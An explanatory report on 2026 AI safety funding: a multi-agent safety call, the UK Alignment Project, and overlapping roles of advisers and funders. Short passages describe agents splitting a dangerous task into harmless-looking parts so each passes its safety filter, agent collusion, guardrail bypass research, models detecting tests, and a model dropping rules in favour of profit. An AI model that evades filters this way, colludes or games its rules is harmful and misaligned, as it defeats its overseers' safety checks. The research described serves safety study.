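On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names the partners as Google DeepMind, Google's philanthropic arm Google.org, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation is a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems.

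The funders were mainly concerned with agents that belong to different people or companies. Even if each agent is safe when tested alone, a group can behave in ways that none of its members would. For example, agents might divide a dangerous task into parts that look harmless, so that each agent's safety filter allows its part.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research into four areas. The first is building realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, and the second is studying how networks of agents behave and fail. The third is strengthening the systems that agents use to prove their identity, earn a reputation and make binding commitments. The fourth is oversight, including ways to detect collusion and trace a failure to the agent that caused it.

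The funders gave special weight to the test environments because work in the other areas depends on them. They excluded single-agent safety research and solutions that require one owner to control every agent. They also excluded simple game theory exercises unless the applicant had a credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents.

Schmidt Sciences says the call drew inspiration from publications by three of the funders: a Google DeepMind paper on powerful AI emerging from networks of weaker systems, ARIA's plans for secure agreements between agents, and a Cooperative AI Foundation report on multi-agent risks.

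Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Projects last one or two years, with grants of up to $300,000 in the first tier and $300,000 to $1 million in the second. If the funders spend the full $10 million on awards, they will support at least ten projects.

The criteria are close to those of the Science of Trustworthy AI call, with two additions. Applicants must show that commercial incentives are unlikely to lead companies to solve the problem. They must also allow for "funder-specific considerations", the closest the partners come to explaining how they divide the decisions. All the partners consider applications jointly, and any that fund a project may attach their own conditions to the award.

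This wording suggests that the partners assign projects to individual funders or small groups of them, rather than paying for everything from a shared fund. They have not said how much each contributes, whether they vote, or whether one funder can support a project that the others reject. Managing the operations does not by itself give Schmidt Sciences the final say.

Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs to 10%, but only for the projects it funds. Applicants had to prepare a budget before knowing who would fund them, so the safe choice was to stay within the limit.

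Google DeepMind expected the partners to announce the winners in autumn 2026. On 23 November, Schmidt Sciences' home page showed no awards from the joint call.

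## People and funders with more than one role

Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, two of the five funders of the multi-agent call, also back the Alignment Project. Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter both advise the Alignment Project and have received grants from Schmidt Sciences. Bengio also founded a non-profit that won an Alignment Project grant, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls one of the project's corporate funders.

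An overlap matters most when a person or funder holds the roles at the same time and at least one role carries some power over the money. Checking this requires knowing when each role began and when a reliable source last confirmed it. Official biographies can be out of date. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute still described Bengio on the project's website as scientific director of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, although the UK government had called him Mila's founder and scientific adviser in February.

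| Person | Role | First dated record | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Schmidt Sciences grantee | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Bengio | Alignment Project adviser | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Bengio | Founder of LawZero, an Alignment Project grantee | July 2025 as founder; grant announced February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Bengio | Member of AISI's own advisory board | Start date not given | June 2026 |
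| Kolter | OpenAI board member | August 2024 | September 2026, on the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Kolter | Schmidt Sciences grantee | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Kolter | Alignment Project adviser | July 2025 | June 2026 |

### Bengio and the LawZero grant

Bengio was at Mila when Schmidt Sciences announced its first cohort. Its programme page lists the projects without the researchers' names, but one title includes the phrase "a Cautious Scientist AI". That project is probably Bengio's, since LawZero calls the system it is developing Scientist AI.

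The AI Security Institute announced LawZero's grant in February 2026. LawZero's Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue its own goals, which would make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its web data.

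Throughout the Alignment Project's grant competition, Bengio was both an adviser to the project and the founder of LawZero, which won a grant. The government named him as an adviser on 30 July 2025, the day applications opened, and Schmidt Sciences (2025) identified him as LawZero's founder the same day. When AISI announced the awards, it presented LawZero as the first of three example projects and named Bengio as its founder, but did not mention that he advised the project. The announcement also did not give the size of LawZero's grant or name its funder.

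None of this shows that Bengio took part in the decision, and the advisers had no formal role in it. An adviser who helped set the research priorities could still have gained an advantage earlier, by knowing what the funder was looking for. It is unclear how much the advisers contributed to the priorities before the call opened.

Bengio also works with AISI outside the grant schemes, sitting on its own advisory board and chairing the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a secretariat of nine people from AISI and five from Mila. AISI's experts also first reviewed the Alignment Project applications, so some of LawZero's reviewers may have known Bengio professionally.

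Canada's government backs the Alignment Project through its AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that the government had also signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. The institute's known awards in the Alignment Project went to other researchers.

### Kolter and OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August 2024 that it had appointed Kolter to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Six months later, Schmidt Sciences announced a grant for Kolter to study adversarial transfer, in which an attack designed for one AI model also works on others. Kolter had published research in 2023 on ways to bypass the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*.

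OpenAI gave the whole Schmidt cohort access to its models, so Kolter's project could use models from a company on whose board Kolter sat. The university disclosed both the access and the board seat in its announcement. This kind of research can expose weaknesses in OpenAI's products as easily as in its competitors', so the connection does not suggest an obvious bias in either direction.

Kolter's position changed when OpenAI restructured in late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the company it controls, though Kolter would have "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still listed Kolter as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI.

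OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026, when Kolter had been an adviser for almost seven months. OpenAI did not say whether the Foundation or the company would pay. If it was the Foundation, Kolter sat on the donor's board. There is no evidence that Kolter proposed the grant, approved it or influenced how AISI spent it.

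The government's press release about OpenAI's money described Kolter only as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon. The government's list of advisers did not mention Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board either, although Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* had already reported it at the launch.

Kolter has also had business roles. Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, lists Kolter as co-founder and chief technical adviser of the security company Gray Swan AI and as chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch. A thorough check would include searching for both companies among the applicants and grantees.

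### Did OpenAI's money affect the selection?

OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) was roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million and nearly half of the £12 million that arrived in February 2026. OpenAI said its funding did not "influence the existing process" and would pay for more projects that had already passed the Alignment Project's vetting.

The timing gives this some support. AISI had planned to notify applicants in November 2025. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced on 10 February that three of its researchers had won funding. The government publicised OpenAI's contribution about ten days later. AISI had therefore chosen at least one project before the gift was public, though OpenAI and AISI must have discussed the money earlier.

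At the first round's average of up to £450,000 a project, £5.6 million would pay for about a dozen projects. OpenAI did not explain how AISI chose the additional ones. The most natural reading of its statement is that AISI had already ranked the proposals and worked further down the list, in which case OpenAI would have had no say in which ones benefited. AISI has not published a ranking that would confirm this.

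The statement also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon joined at the launch, and the AI Security Institute's rules allowed either company to score proposals by its own criteria.

Canada's contribution shows how a funder can attach its money to particular projects. CIFAR said while applications were open that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, names the four projects that received it:

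- Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to seek safety guarantees for groups of AI agents.
- Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is testing whether corrective training is a reliable way to remove bad behaviour.
- Yonatan Kahn at Toronto is using simulated particle physics data to study how AI systems learn.
- Bei Jiang at Alberta is estimating the probability of failures too rare for ordinary tests to reveal.

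Each project receives $165,000 for one year and may get a second year. Canadian researchers could receive this funding, which was not available to anyone else. It is unclear whether CIFAR chose the four projects itself or accepted AISI's recommendations.

### Funders active in several schemes

Many of the same organisations also support the AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and has more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences among the fund's supporters.

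| Organisation | Joined the Alignment Project | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | Runs its own AI safety programme, manages operations for the multi-agent call and supported the AI Safety Fund |
| ARIA | July 2025 | Funds the multi-agent call and runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI |
| UKRI | July 2025 | Two of its bodies ran the assessment for the Systemic Safety Grants |
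| Anthropic | July 2025 | Supported the AI Safety Fund |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Gave Schmidt Sciences' first cohort access to its models and supported the AI Safety Fund |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Supported the AI Safety Fund |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project |

Schmidt Sciences can choose grantees in its own safety programme and, as a coalition funder, could score applications to the Alignment Project. Mark Greaves, who heads the division that includes the safety programme, also spoke for Schmidt Sciences when it joined the Alignment Project, so that division probably handles both. Renaissance Philanthropy's documented role is administrative. AISI counts it among the project's backers, but it's unclear whether Renaissance contributed its own money.

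According to Transformer, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, almost four times the £15 million that AISI's Alignment Project had at its launch. ARIA therefore has plenty of influence over AI safety research without it.

A government institute runs the Alignment Project's competition, whereas an association of AI companies manages the AI Safety Fund, which those companies helped to pay for. The association is the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It took over the fund from an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

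Applicants can also take part in more than one scheme. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the three ELLIS researchers, also has an award from Schmidt Sciences. The ELLIS project examines whether AI models can tell when they are being tested, and its two-year grant supports five researchers. The AI Security Institute allows projects to receive money from other sources if applicants declare it.

### Checking the other advisers

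AISI's February 2026 announcement links to the full list of awards. Comparing every project's organisation and team with the seven advisers' current employers, companies and charities could reveal further overlaps.

About a dozen of the awards also appear in separate announcements or papers. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of them, including one for Ben Van Roy's mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports an award to Smolin and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University for work on trust between humans and AI. Among this dozen, LawZero is the only organisation where an adviser is known to hold a post. The sample is too small to rule out such ties among the other 50 or so awards, and comparing employers would not reveal whether an adviser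 had supervised an applicant or written papers with one.

Former jobs can also suggest a conflict, although they are weaker evidence. According to AISI's website, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Christopher Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The website also lists Jade Leung, then chief technology officer, as a former leader of OpenAI's governance team. OpenAI later became a funder of the Alignment Project, and Oxford leads three of the Systemic Safety projects. AISI has not said whether any of the three took part in the relevant decisions.

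### What the conflict rules cover

The rule that kept Research Sponsors off the Alignment Project's final panel does not apply to advisers or funders. AISI's general promise to consider conflicts of interest might cover them. If Bengio had reviewed applications, AISI would presumably have barred him from judging LawZero's. It might also have kept him away from rival proposals, since rejecting a competitor can help an applicant as much as a good score. AISI did not say whether people had to declare conflicts in writing, or whether someone with a conflict left the discussion or only abstained from voting. It also did not say whether the promise applied to coalition funders scoring proposals by their own criteria.

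### The concern about influence, and the reply

Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, as welcoming OpenAI's and Microsoft's contributions but wanting more national control of data infrastructure. He warned about "foreign-owned tech giants that exert undue influence" over national data. He did not criticize the choice of grants, and Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon for customers.

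If the same few experts and companies appear in every grant scheme, their view of which safety problems matter may crowd out others. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a company they hope will fund them again.

OpenAI replies that independent researchers should pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". Company links are hard to avoid because, according to Schmidt Sciences, leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. A funder that excluded everyone connected to those companies would lose many of the people who understand the technology best. This is a good reason to have such people as advisers, but a weaker one for letting them judge grants. The Alignment Project's advisers are not known to have judged any.

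At least one team with Alignment Project funding has published results that are awkward for Anthropic, one of the project's funders. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined a technique that Anthropic has studied, in which developers train a model on documents about good behaviour before teaching it specific tasks. In one experiment, a model learned a set of rules for assigning trading ships. It followed the rules 90% of the time when its later training examples were equally consistent with obeying them and maximising profit. When the researchers changed 2% of those examples to favour profit, it followed the rules 13% of the time. They concluded that there was not enough public evidence to be confident that the technique could solve the main difficulties of alignment.

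A grant from the project did not prevent this team from questioning a method in which one of the project's backers has an interest. However, one critical paper cannot rule out that company money sometimes affects what researchers study or publish.

The available documents do not show whether Bengio, Kolter or anyone else stepped aside from a decision. AISI could clear up much of this by publishing who sits on its panel and Selection Board, their declared interests and who funded each project. Anyone can also request those records under the Freedom of Information Act because AISI is part of a government department, although officials may withhold some personal or commercial details.
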